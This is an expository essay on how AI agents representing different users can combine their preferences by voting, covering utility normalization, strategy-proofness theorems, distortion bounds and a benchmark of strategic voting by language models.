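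The philosopher Daniel Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, objects to the function itself. Psychology can explain how upbringing and experience give a person certain preferences. But comparing two people would require laws that link each pattern of preferences to a shared measure of how well the world satisfies it, and he sees no evidence for such laws.

In practice, the difficulty of comparing utilities depends largely on how much the travelers differ. If one relative has a bad back, the others can imagine fairly well how much a night on the ground would hurt. Differences of taste are harder to judge. Harsanyi gives the example of people who claim great enjoyment from an esoteric form of abstract art. An outsider may have no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. An agent's report about its user raises the same difficulty,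 and the agent may also be exaggerating.

### Do these utilities measure welfare?

Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted the mathematics of the theorem but denied that it supports maximizing total welfare. The theorem's utilities come from choices between gambles, and the proof doesn't show that they measure how well a person's life goes. Suppose two people each have a utility equal to the square root of their welfare. Their utilities add up to 4.47 if each has five units of welfare, but only 3.16 if one has ten and the other has none. A group that maximizes total utility must prefer the equal division, although total welfare is ten in both cases.

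For voting agents, this means that a user's caution can be mistaken for a stronger preference. On a scale from 0 to 1, a user with square-root utility rates an option halfway between the worst and best in welfare at 0.71, while a risk-neutral user rates it at 0.5, so compromises get higher scores from cautious users.

Greaves replies that the objection assumes a precise quantity of welfare that exists independently of how it is measured. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the idea with boxes in a warehouse, where "twice the size" could refer to length, area or volume. On Greaves's view, the meaning of words such as "well-being" was similarly unsettled before decision theory, and Harsanyi was entitled to settle it by using gambles. Her reply is useful to a designer, since agents can at least answer questions about gambles, but it concerns only the spacing of options on one person's scale.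 Greaves also accepts the separate objection that Harsanyi established weighted sums, not equally weighted ones.

Hausman argues that if utility is nothing more than an index of preference, the only way to compare people's utilities is to count everyone's worst conceivable outcome as 0 and everyone's best as 1. Two people at the bottom of their rankings have no preferences satisfied, so neither can be lower than the other. The method works only if preferences have a top and a bottom. It also implies, oddly, that someone good at imagining bliss is worse off than someone in the same circumstances who isn't. Hausman takes this as a reason to deny that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. In a reply, Ruth Weintraub (1996) contends that his arguments for the zero-one scale fail.

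Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, arrive at zero-one scales by a different argument. They add to Harsanyi's premises a requirement to treat individuals alike and limits on which alternatives may affect the group's ranking. One version of these limits sets the ends of the scale using only the options on the ballot, and another uses all possible options. The two versions can select different winners, so a planner who accepts zero-one scaling still has to choose between them.

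### The utility monster

Robert Nozick's utility monster gains so much more utility from everything than others do that a group maximizing total utility gives it whatever it wants. Multiplying agent 2's numbers by 1,000 makes it a utility monster.

Dividing the other agents' numbers by 1,000 would have the same effect on the choice, but nobody would then call agent 2 unusually sensitive. A utility monster is an agent to which the chosen scale gives most of the influence, so calling an agent a monster has no meaning until the group has chosen a scale.

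Once there is a scale, the charge that an agent has too much influence makes sense, but an agent may deserve great influence. Peitler and Schlag retell an example in which four children prefer *x*, which gives them 1,001 toys each, to *y*, which gives them 1,000 each. A fifth child dies under *x* and lives under *y*. On any decent scale, the fifth child outvotes the other four.

Other scales also create utility monsters, with less justification. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends comparing utility between people using Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. If every noticeable step counts the same, a traveler who can distinguish a hundred levels of comfort has ten times the influence of one who can distinguish ten.

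### Where a scale could come from

Money is the obvious candidate. Suppose the relatives represented by agents 1 and 3 would pay €10 for each unit in the table, and agent 2's relative, who is much richer, would pay €60. A is then worth €200, B €590 and C €600, so the family chooses C, which two of its three members like least. If all three would pay €10 per unit, A would win. The richer relative need not care more about the trip, because €60 may be a smaller sacrifice for someone with more money. Payments can discourage exaggeration, as the Clarke tax does, but they don't remove this bias toward the rich.

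Money amounts may not share a unit in a stricter sense. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, count utilities as comparable when some standard transfer raises everyone's number by the same amount, wherever they start. They compare two taxes that raise equal revenue from three households. By a common money measure, the first tax does more harm (1.55 against 1.31). The ranking reverses when harm is measured in equal proportional changes to everything a household consumes, which does meet their condition (0.65 for the first tax against 0.88 for the second).

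Their condition suggests using a common resource as the unit, such as an extra day of vacation or, for coding agents, an hour of computing time. Everyone must want more of it, and an extra unit must not change how anyone ranks the options. The choice of resource still matters. If each agent values a free dinner at one unit in the table, measuring in dinners doesn't change the totals, and A wins. If agents 1 and 3 value an extra day of vacation at two units but agent 2 values it at one, measuring in days gives A 10, B 13.5 and C 10, so B wins. Using either resource assumes that one more of it matters equally to everybody. That is hard to believe of an hour of computing time when one engineer has a deadline tonight and the other has none.

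The remaining option is for whoever builds or governs the group to set the weights. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), on systems with many agents, notes that comparisons between individuals enter Harsanyi's formula through these weights. A company that owns all the agents can reasonably decide that security counts double, since the weights then express its own priorities. When the agents answer to different principals, the same decision favors some principals over others.

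The way reported utilities are rescaled before they are added can change which option wins. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values* (2026) represents each stakeholder's priorities as a list of weights on several criteria, rescales each list so that its squares sum to 1, and averages the lists. The paper mentions that the weights themselves could be made to sum to 1 instead. Suppose one stakeholder cares only about the first of two criteria, with weights (1, 0), and another has weights (0.6, 0.8). The first method gives average weights of 0.8 and 0.4, and the alternative gives 0.71 and 0.29. Suppose also that patient A scores 1 on the first criterion and 0 on the second, while patient B scores 0 and 2.2. Patient B wins by 0.88 to 0.8 under the first method, but patient A wins by 0.71 to 0.63 under the alternative.

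A planner who can adjust the weights after seeing the options can justify almost any of them, so the parties should agree on the weights beforehand. They also need to limit the numbers that agents can report. If the family gives agent 2 half weight but lets it report any number, agent 2 can cancel the weight by doubling its numbers.

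## Score ballots on a fixed scale, and rankings as the alternative

A fixed scale stops agents from inflating their numbers without limit. Each agent gives its worst option 0 and its best option 10, and scores the rest in proportion to its utilities:

score(*x*) = 10 · (*u*(*x*) − *u*(worst)) / (*u*(best) − *u*(worst)).

This rescaling is called range normalization. Adding the scores and picking the option with the highest total is called range voting. If agent 2 multiplies its utilities by 1.5, or by 1,000, its scores stay the same, because the top and bottom of the fraction grow by the same factor. The family's table already runs from 0 to 10, so the totals for A, B and C are still 20, 19 and 10, and A wins.

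Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, admit that adding utilities on this scale is "arguably ad hoc", but point out that asking for scores between 0 and 1 makes no sense unless voters know what the end points stand for. The scale gives an agent whose user hardly cares which itinerary wins as much influence as one whose user physically can't manage one of them. With only two options, every ballot consists of a 10 and a 0, so range voting becomes majority rule, and an agent with a large stake can no longer outvote two with small ones.

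An option's scores also depend on the other options on the ballot. Suppose the family adds the option of staying at home. Agents 2 and 3 dislike it as much as their worst itineraries, so their scores don't change. Agent 1 dislikes it so much that C now lies halfway between staying at home and A, so agent 1's scores for A, B and C become 10, 8.5 and 5. The new totals are 20, 20.5 and 15, so B beats A, although nobody wants to stay at home. Agent 2 therefore has a reason to propose options that agent 1 will hate.

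### Why scores drift to the ends of the scale

Range normalization fixes an agent's highest and lowest scores but lets the agent choose the scores in between. Agent 2 can report 10 for B instead of 8. The totals become 20, 21 and 10, so B wins and agent 2 gets an outcome worth 8 to it instead of 0. Either of the other agents can reverse this by lowering its score for B to 0.

An agent that knows all the other ballots never needs a middle score. It gives 10 to the best option it can still get elected and 0 to the rest, since no other ballot would help that option more.

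An agent that is unsure how the others will vote has to weigh possible ties. Raising its score for option *x* by a small amount *δ* matters only if *x* is almost tied for first place with some other option *y*. If *p*(*x*, *y*) measures how likely that near-tie is, the expected gain is about

*δ* · Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) · (*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)), summed over the other options *y*.

In a large group, one ballot barely affects which ties are likely, so the sum is the same whether *x* has a score of 2 or 9. The agent should therefore give *x* a 10 if the sum is positive and a 0 if it is negative. For agent 2 and option B, the sum is 8 · *p*(B, A) − 2 · *p*(B, C), so agent 2 should give B a 10 unless a tie between B and C is more than four times as likely as a tie between B and A.

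In a small group, a middle score can occasionally be best. Suppose agent 2 thinks the other two agents' scores add up to either 14 for A, 10 for B and 0 for C, or 0 for A, 13 for B and 10 for C. It gives A 0 and C 10. If it gives B 5, B wins in the first case and C in the second, which is the best it can do in each. Giving B 10 would make B win both times, and giving B 0 would let A win in the first case.

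If every agent uses only 0 and 10, range voting turns into approval voting, in which each voter approves as many options as it likes and the option with the most approvals wins. When all ties are equally likely, an agent following the formula approves every option it values above its own average across the options. Agent 1 then approves A and B, agent 2 approves B and C, and agent 3 approves only A. A and B tie with two approvals each, and the ballots no longer show that B is worth 7 to agent 1 and 8 to agent 2.

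Some agents may be better at exaggerating than others. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, notes that a rule open to manipulation rewards voters for learning what others want, which is unfair when some have more resources to do so. A user whose agent is more capable, or can see the other ballots, would get more of what they want even though every agent uses the same scale.

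### Rules that reward no misreport

Adding the scores differently would not solve the problem. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that any rule that picks one winner without using chance has at least one of three defects: some agent can sometimes gain by misreporting, one agent always gets its favorite, or at most two options can ever win. The theorem assumes that agents may have any preferences. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) states it for ranked ballots, but Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen note that it also holds for ballots with scores.

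Scores don't help a strategy-proof rule that doesn't use chance, because such a rule has to ignore intensity. Suppose one agent changes its scores but not its ranking, the other ballots stay the same, and the winner changes from *x* to *y*. If the agent ranks *x* higher, it would gain by sending the first set of scores when the second is true. If it ranks *y* higher, it would gain by sending the second set when the first is true. Either way, the rule is not strategy-proof.

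Lotteries offer slightly more room. Gibbard's 1977 paper covers rules that turn rankings without ties into a probability for each option. He calls a rule "unilateral" if only one voter's ballot counts and "duple" if only two fixed options can win. Every strategy-proof rule of this kind, he proved, is a random mixture of unilateral and duple rules. Two of his examples can be tried on the family:

- Draw one ballot at random and choose its favorite. As when the family averaged its members' choices, A wins with probability two thirds and C with probability one third.
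- Draw two options at random and let the majority decide between them. A again wins with probability two thirds, but B wins with probability one third.

Gibbard considered both rules unattractive. The second can elect an option even when every agent prefers another one, if that other option isn't drawn. A strategy-proof rule for three or more options that never does this must be a random dictatorship, which picks one agent according to fixed probabilities and elects its favorite. The first rule is a random dictatorship in which every agent is equally likely to be picked.

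Even a random dictatorship can leave everyone worse off than necessary. Here it gives the three agents expected utilities of 6.7, 3.3 and 6.7, while a coin flip between A and B would give them 8.5, 4 and 7. Gibbard also proved that the only strategy-proof way to avoid this kind of waste is to make one agent a permanent dictator.

These results concern rankings, but a lottery can't make honest use of scores if it must also respect unanimity, meaning that an option wins for certain when it is everyone's favorite. Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 that the strategy-proof rules that respect unanimity are exactly the random dictatorships, provided that there are at least three options and that agents may have any utilities and compare lotteries by expected utility. Hylland never published his proof. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gave a simpler one, and their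 2008 correction, published under the same title, replaced a faulty step.

Dutta and his co-authors give an extreme example of how a random dictatorship passes over compromises such as B. Each of 1,000 voters has a different favorite among 1,001 options, and all of them rank the remaining option second. That option can never win, even if every voter likes it almost as much as its own favorite.

They found an exception: strategy-proof rules other than random dictatorships exist when any two options that an agent values differently are at least some minimum distance apart in utility. These rules approach random dictatorships as that distance shrinks to zero. Allowing only whole-number scores on the ballot does not create this exception, because the minimum distance must hold for the agents' true utilities.

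### Giving up unanimity, or some preferences

A designer who gives up unanimity can elicit intensity honestly. One way with three options is to draw a ballot at random and look at its score *s* for the middle option, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule then picks the ballot's favorite with probability (4 − *s*²)/6, the middle option with probability (1 + 2*s*)/6, and the last option otherwise. If the agent's true utility for the middle option is *t*, its expected utility is

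(4 − *s*² + *t* + 2*st*)/6 = (4 + *t* + *t*² − (*s* − *t*)²)/6,

which is highest when *s* = *t*. Agent 2's ballot has *s* = 0.8, so drawing it would elect C with a chance of 56%, B with 43% and A with just under 1%. But if all three agents submitted this ballot, their shared favorite C would still lose 44% of the time.

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen used this type of quadratic lottery to test how much honest intensity reports can add. They measured the share of the maximum total utility that a rule guarantees, with each agent's utilities running from 0 to 1. For three options and many voters, choosing a random voter's favorite guarantees about 0.5, and no strategy-proof rule based on rankings guarantees more than 0.641. Mixing the quadratic lottery with the random favorite guarantees more than 0.660, so scores help, but only slightly. They also proved that no strategy-proof rule, even one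 that uses scores, can guarantee 0.94.

Lederer instead requires honesty to be best only for agents with certain utility functions. One of his rules picks the option that a majority ranks first, if there is one, and otherwise chooses at random among all options that somebody ranks first. With three options, honesty is always best for an agent whose favorite beats its second choice by at least as much as its second choice beats its last. This includes agent 3, whose gaps are 6 and 4. Agent 1's gaps are 3 and 7, and it would sometimes lie. If one of the other agents voted for B and the other for C, an honest vote for A would lead to a three-way lottery worth 5.7 to agent 1 on average, while a vote for B would make B win, which is worth 7 to it.

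Agents fail this condition when they would welcome a compromise. Lederer proves that when agents are nearly indifferent between their two favorites, no such rule can be much more decisive than a random dictatorship, unless it sometimes elects an option that everyone ranks below another. A group that can't charge its agents therefore has to tolerate some misreporting, ignore the intensity of preferences, or leave much of the decision to chance. These theorems don't apply to the Clarke tax because it makes agents pay, but it assumes that money and outcomes can be measured in the same unit.

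### Do language models find the profitable ballots?

The theorems guarantee only that a voter can gain by misreporting in some situation. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for measuring how often an AI agent would notice. A language model gets a preference ranking, the other four voters' ballots, the voting rule and the order for breaking ties, and then submits a ballot. A program tries all the ballots the model could have cast (at most 120) and lists those that produce a winner higher in the model's ranking than the honest ballot does.

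In one example, two voters rank the options *a*, *b*, *c* and *b*, *c*, *a*, and the model's ranking is *c*, *b*, *a*. The option with the most first places wins, and ties go to *a*. If the model votes honestly, each option has one first place and *a* wins, which is the model's worst result. If the model puts *b* first instead, *b* wins with two first places.

The benchmark has 600 elections with three to five options, divided equally among five voting rules. In half of the elections, a model can get a better result by misreporting. The other half test whether models misreport even when it can't help them. The prompt has four versions. One asks for an honest vote, another asks for the best result, a third stresses that honesty matters, and the fourth casts the model as an expert in voting theory.

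The paper reports no results from language models. It gives the performance of a voter that picks a valid ballot at random, which later results will have to beat:

| Rule | Random ballots that pay, when some ballot does |
|---|---|
| Borda (points for each place in the ranking) | 12.8% |
| Approval | 18.7% |
| Copeland (most wins in head-to-head majority votes) | 21.7% |
| Plurality (most first places) | 26.9% |
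| Instant runoff (repeatedly drop the option with fewest first places) | 29.9% |

Overall, random ballots succeed in 22.0% of the elections where a misreport can help the voter, so a model that succeeds in a fifth of those elections would show no strategic skill. When no misreport would help, 92.8% of random ballots are still dishonest, because few of the valid ballots are honest.

A voting rule may be hard to manipulate on purpose even if random ballots often succeed. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100,000 small neural networks that had only limited information about the other votes. Borda was comparatively easy for the networks to manipulate and instant runoff comparatively difficult, the reverse of the order in the table.

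*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) offers some evidence from a related setting, in which rules pair language-model agents with partners according to the preferences they report. Under the Boston mechanism, which satisfies as many first choices as it can before turning to second choices, agents that misreported got better partners and left other agents worse off. Under EADA, a more complicated rule, misreports often backfired, even where a profitable one should have existed. The experiment could not show whether those agents misunderstood the rule or were overthinking it.

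The agents in the matching experiment knew everyone's preferences. In a small vote, an agent with the same knowledge and the ability to run code could copy the benchmark's method and try every ballot, so a complicated rule would offer little protection. Secret, simultaneous ballots would probably help more, though an agent could still guess what the others want.

### What rankings leave out

A group could instead collect only rankings. The choice of unit then can't affect the result, because multiplying an agent's utilities by a positive number doesn't change its ranking. Agents can still gain by misreporting, as the example with *a*, *b* and *c* shows, but they can't exaggerate how strong their preferences are.

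The drawback of rankings is that very different situations can produce the same ballots. Agents 1 and 3 both rank the itineraries A, B, C, although B is worth 7 to one and 4 to the other. If B were worth 9.9 to every agent, its total would be 29.7 against 20 for A, but the rankings would not change.

Distortion measures how costly this can be. For a voting rule *f*, it is the largest possible value of

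(highest total utility of any option) / (total utility of the option *f* picks),

over all rankings and all utilities that fit them. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always finds the best option. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example with two options. Half the voters prefer *a*, but only just, and value each option at about 1/2. The other half value *b* at 1 and *a* at 0. The rankings are evenly split, so a rule might pick *a*, which has only a third of *b*'s total.

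For plurality, the distortion is at most *m*² when there are *m* options and each agent's utilities are non-negative and sum to 1. With *n* agents, the winner has at least *n*/*m* first places, because that is the average per option. Each agent's favorite is worth at least 1/*m* to it, since *m* utilities that sum to 1 can't all be smaller than that. The winner's total is therefore at least *n*/*m*². No option is worth more than 1 to any agent, so no total exceeds *n*, and the ratio of the best total to the winner's is at most *m*².

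No deterministic rule can improve on the order of *m*². Suppose *m* − 2 options split the first places equally, and each of the other two is second on half the ballots. Whichever option the rule picks, its only support may come from a group of *n*/(*m* − 2) agents that value everything at 1/*m*. A second-place option that the rule did not pick may be worth 1/2 to nearly half the agents, for a total of about *n*/4. The ratio is then about *m*(*m* − 2)/4, or 20 with ten options.

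The better-known *m*² bound comes partly from requiring each voter's utilities to sum to 1. If utilities run from 0 to 1 instead, each voter's first choice has utility 1, so the plurality winner's total is at least *n*/*m*. No option can total more than *n*, so the distortion is at most *m*.

Lotteries reduce the worst case further. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2024) presents a randomized rule with distortion of order √*m*, which is the best possible. The rule uses small committees of options, chosen so that few agents would prefer any one outside option to every member. Representing many groups also protects total utility, because a large group whose favorites are neglected may be the one that cares most.

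The best achievable orders of growth, leaving out constant factors, are:

| Type of rule | Utilities sum to 1 | Utilities run from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No chance | *m*² | *m* |
| Lottery | √*m* | √*m* |
| Strategy-proof lottery | √(*m* log *m*) | *m*^(2/3) |

When utilities sum to 1, requiring strategy-proofness makes the worst case only slightly worse. The harmonic rule achieves the bound in the first column of the last row. Half the time, it picks an option at random. Otherwise, each option gets 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second, 1/3 for each third and so on, and wins with probability proportional to its points.

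However, a rule with a good worst case can do poorly in an ordinary one. In the family's vote, the harmonic rule picks A with probability 38%, B with 30% and C with 32%. Its expected total is 16.5, while plurality picks A and gets 20.

Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues therefore study the average case in *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023). They assume that every utility is drawn independently from the same distribution between 0 and 1. Majority rule is then the best possible rule for two options, whatever the distribution. For more options, they propose binomial voting, which awards fixed points for each place in a ranking. With three options the points are 7, 4 and 1, so A wins with 15 points, against 12 for B and 9 for C. If the distribution's median is 0.6, binomial voting achieves at least 30% of the highest expected total utility that any ranking rule could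 reach.

Independent draws from a single distribution suit a group of similar users, but not a group in which one user predictably has more at stake than the others. Intensity would matter most in the second kind of group.

### A few questions about intensity

A group can also combine rankings with a few scores. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) describes methods in which each agent ranks the options and then answers a few questions about how much particular options are worth to it. In the simplest method, each agent reports the values of its top *λ* options, and the option with the largest total wins. With *m* options, the distortion of this method is at most 1 + (*m* − 1)/*λ*. For 100 options and ten questions per agent, the bound is 10.9.

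A better method uses binary search to find the last option in an agent's ranking that is worth at least some fraction of the favorite, say half. With 100 options this takes about seven questions. The method then assigns that option's value to every option ranked between it and the favorite, so it may underestimate an option but never overestimates it. Repeating the search with smaller fractions refines the estimates. With *m* options, order log *m* questions reduce the distortion to order √*m*, which matches the best lottery without using chance. With order (log *m*)² questions, the distortion stays below a constant however many options there are.

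On the family's scale from 0 to 10, one question per agent is enough, because only the value of B is unknown. But agent 2 can answer 10 instead of 8, just as it could on a score ballot. Amanatidis and colleagues show that answers off by a constant factor only worsen the constants in their bounds. This fits the example, where the false answer makes B win but the family loses only one of 20 units of utility. Limited exaggeration may therefore be tolerable for the group even when it determines which agent's preferred option wins.

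### The scale behind the bounds

All the bounds for rankings assume that the agents' utilities are on a common scale. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, point out that without any such assumption, no deterministic rule has bounded distortion, and the best lottery for a large group picks an option completely at random. A single agent might value its favorite a million times more than the others value anything, and its ranking would not show this.

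The questions about value avoid this problem only if the agents answer in a common unit, such as money. Amanatidis and colleagues need no normalization for these questions because the answers are numbers that the group can add, but without a common unit, the group is still adding raw utilities. Their other type of question asks whether one option is at least, say, twice as good as another. Each agent can answer this in its own unit, but the answer depends on where the zero of its scale lies, and the proof again assumes utilities that sum to 1 or run from 0 to 1.

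Other assumptions give better bounds. Suppose agents and options are points in a space, and an option is worse for an agent the farther away it is, in proportion to the distance. The best rule that doesn't use chance then never chooses an option whose total distance from the agents is more than three times the lowest possible. This assumes that a given distance is equally bad for every agent. Ge and colleagues describe each option by *d* attributes and each agent by the weight it puts on them. Their best lottery has distortion of order √*d* regardless of the number of options, which is useful when the options are all the possible replies of a chatbot. But each agent's weights must sum to 1, so this model also assumes that every agent should have equal influence.

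The choice between the two usual scales can also decide the winner. If agent 3's utility for B rises from 4 to 5.5 and the rest of the family's table stays the same, B beats A by 20.5 to 20 on the scale from 0 to 10. If each agent instead divides its numbers by their sum, A beats B by 1.23 to 1.21. Dividing by the sum shrinks the scores of an agent that likes several options, and agents 1 and 2 both like B in addition to their favorites. A third method is to equalize the variance of each agent's scores.

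## Equalizing variance, and multiplying instead of adding

To equalize variance, a program subtracts an agent's average utility from each of its utilities and divides the results by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around the average. With *m* options,

score(*x*) = (*u*(*x*) − *μ*) / *σ*, where *μ* = Σ *u*(*y*)/*m* and *σ*² = Σ (*u*(*y*) − *μ*)²/*m*.

Every agent's scores then have mean 0 and variance 1, and multiplying its utilities by 1,000 changes nothing. Agent 2's utilities of 0, 8 and 10 have mean 6 and standard deviation 4.32, so its score for A is −6/4.32 = −1.39. The family's table becomes:

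| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1.03 | 0.32 | −1.35 |
| Agent 2 | −1.39 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Agent 3 | 1.30 | −0.16 | −1.14 |
| Total | 0.94 | 0.62 | −1.56 |

A wins, as it did on the scale from 0 to 10, but the two scales can produce different winners. If agent 3 valued B at 5.2 instead of 4, B would win 20.2 to 20 on the scale from 0 to 10, while A would win 0.85 to 0.81 with equal variances.

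### What an equal say could mean

Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend variance normalization in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They write mostly about one person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but the mathematics is the same for a group. Each theory corresponds to an agent, and the person's credence in it (their degree of belief) corresponds to a voting weight. They want parties with equal weight to have an equal say.

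Some scales fail this test. Amartya Sen mentioned giving each person's worst option 0 and making the utilities sum to 1. Suppose there are ten options. One agent likes nine of them equally and hates the tenth, while another likes one and is indifferent between the other nine. Their preferences are mirror images, but on this scale the gap between best and worst is 1/9 for the first agent and 1 for the second, which therefore has nine times the influence. Giving every agent the same gap between its best option and its average reverses the bias. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* points out an attraction of that scale, though it doesn't make the bias any fairer: the gap is exactly how much an agent ignorant of its own utilities would gain by learning them, since it would otherwise have to choose at random.

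Range normalization treats mirror images alike, but it favors parties that sort everything into two groups. In the paper's example, Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose extremes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. With equal ranges, a lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so Sophie must not lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family. Equalizing variance reduces this advantage. After normalization, an agent that rates five options 10 and five options 0 has a gap of 2 between best and worst, while an agent that rates one option 10, one 0 and eight 5 has a gap of 4.5.

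Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also give two formal arguments. One is that an agent that values all options equally has no influence, so an agent's distance from indifference can measure its influence. Agent 2's utilities form the point (0, 8, 10). The nearest point with three equal coordinates is (6, 6, 6), at a distance of √(6² + 2² + 4²) = 7.48. This is √3 times the standard deviation, and that factor is the same for every agent, so equal distances mean equal variances.

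The argument depends on measuring distance in a straight line. Summing the absolute differences along each coordinate instead equalizes the mean absolute deviation from the median, and using only the largest difference leads back to range normalization. The three researchers prefer straight-line distance because it treats every direction in the space alike, though they concede that one might prefer another measure on grounds of mathematical taste.

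*Geometry on the Utility Space* (Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues, 2015) offers some indirect support. It proves that only a "round" geometry, which places preferences on a sphere, respects both the structure of utility and the symmetry between options. However, the paper's purpose was to find a neutral way to generate random preferences, and a geometry that works well for that need not measure influence fairly.

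The other argument is based on voting power. If one party gets a tiny amount of extra weight, and we know nothing about how the rest of the weight is divided, the chance that the extra weight switches the decision from *y* to *x* is proportional to the gap between the party's scores for them. If an equal say means an equal chance of changing the decision, the average gap between two options must be the same for every party. This is the mean absolute difference scale. But a party gains more from some changes than from others. Its expected gain is the chance of a switch times the gap, which is proportional to the gap squared. The average squared gap between two randomly drawn options is twice the variance, so equal expected gains require equal variances.

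Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors favor variance because both arguments, in what they consider their most natural form, lead to it. With three options to vote on, the alternatives to variance (range, mean absolute deviation and mean absolute difference) always give the family the same result as each other. The voting-power argument also needs a strong assumption of ignorance, under which every option is equally likely to win. That assumption fails for a family that has talked about its trip, because it knows that C has no chance.

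### Normalizing one decision or many

Narrow normalization rescales utilities separately for each decision. With two options on the ballot, it leads to weighted majority rule, as range normalization does. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that any narrow statistical method can go in circles as a result. Their example has three parties:

| Weight | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
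| 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Y beats X with 0.7 of the weight, Z beats Y with 0.7, and X beats Z with 0.6. Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. For example, if the first vote is between Y and Z and the second is between the winner and X, X wins. If all three options are on one ballot, Z wins.

Broad normalization fixes each agent's scale once, using its average variance over all the decisions it might face. The group then maximizes the same weighted sum every time, so its preferences can't be cyclic. It also allows an agent to have more at stake in one decision than in another. Suppose the family votes on dinner as well as on the trip. Agents 1 and 3 have the same variance in both votes, while agent 2 doesn't care about dinner. Averaging over the two votes halves agent 2's variance and multiplies its scores for the itineraries by 1.41. Agent 2 now scores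 B 2.62 higher than A, while the other two together score A 2.18 higher than B, so B wins.

To apply broad normalization, a group needs a list of possible decisions and a probability for each. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord would use the probabilities a decision-maker assigns before learning anything about the world. They admit that this is hard in practice, but they are looking for a standard of correct choice, not a procedure. A designer of AI agents needs a procedure and could use a log of past votes. The agents would have reason to argue about which votes the log includes, because leaving out votes that an agent cares about raises that agent's weight in the remaining votes.

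In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) implemented a broad version of variance equalization. They trained agents whose decisions combined two moral theories, and averaged each theory's variance over the situations the agent encountered. In one test, a trolley is about to hit several people, and the agent can divert it toward one bystander. The utilitarian theory counts all harm equally, while the other counts only harm that the agent causes. With more people on the track, the agent diverted the trolley at a lower credence in utilitarianism. In a variant with three choices, when the agent's credences in the two theories were similar, it often chose a compromise that was not the best option under either theory.

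### Options that nobody wants

Ecoffet and Lehman then added a "doomsday" action that neither theory would ever choose. In many cases where the agent had previously diverted the trolley, it now did nothing. The two theories value the actions as follows when there are ten people on the track:

| | Divert | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −10 | −300 |
| Other theory | −1 | 0 | −10 |

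For simplicity, this example normalizes variance within a single decision. Without the doomsday option, both theories have a gap of 2 between diverting and doing nothing, so the theory with more credence wins. Adding doomsday shrinks the utilitarian gap to 0.06 and the other theory's gap to 0.22. Utilitarianism now loses even with 70% credence, because most of its variance comes from doomsday, which was never going to win.

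Equal variances protect the family somewhat better than equal ranges. When the family added the option of staying at home, B overtook A on the scale from 0 to 10. With the same utilities and equal variances, A still wins, though its lead falls from 0.32 to 0.10. But if agent 1 disliked staying at home so much that its utility was twice as far below C's as C's is below A's, B would win by 1.55 to 1.52.

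A program could delete any option that every agent likes less than some other one. This would remove both doomsday and staying at home, but Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that it would work in more complex cases. An option that one agent slightly prefers to the rest would remain and could still distort the others' scores.

### When honesty pays

In his essay *Comparing Utilities*, Abram Demski states that variance normalization is strategy-proof if everyone agrees on how likely the outcomes are. Intuitively, an agent that pushes its scores to the ends of the scale increases their variance, and the rule then shrinks all its scores.

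In the family's vote, this protection stops one false report but not another. On the scale from 0 to 10, agent 2 could make B win by reporting 10 for it instead of 8. With equal variances, the same report of (0, 10, 10) fails, and A wins by 0.92 to 0.86. But agent 2 can report (0, 10, 5), and then B wins by 1.38 to 1.11. Because the variance is fixed, agent 2 can raise B's rescaled score by lowering the score for C, its favorite, which can't win anyway. Reporting (0, 10, 9) would be enough.

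The rule is therefore not strategy-proof, and by Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem it could not be. Shared beliefs don't make it strategy-proof either, since all three agents may agree that C has no chance of winning.

Demski's statement does hold under narrower conditions. In a large group, an agent with utilities *u* that submits normalized scores *s* can expect a benefit proportional to

Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) · (*s*(*x*) − *s*(*y*)) · (*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)), summed over all pairs of options,

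where *p*(*x*, *y*) again measures how likely a near-tie between *x* and *y* is. If all near-ties are equally likely, this sum is proportional to the covariance between the scores and the true utilities. With the variance of the scores fixed at 1, the covariance is highest when the scores are the agent's true utilities, normalized. Honesty is then the best policy.

Honest scores can still be best when some pairs of options are more likely to nearly tie than others. Suppose each option has a probability *q*, and the chance of a near-tie between two options is proportional to the product of their probabilities. Honest scores are then best if the program weights each option by *q* when it calculates the mean and variance. The program uses the same weights for everyone, so all agents must share the same beliefs about *q*.

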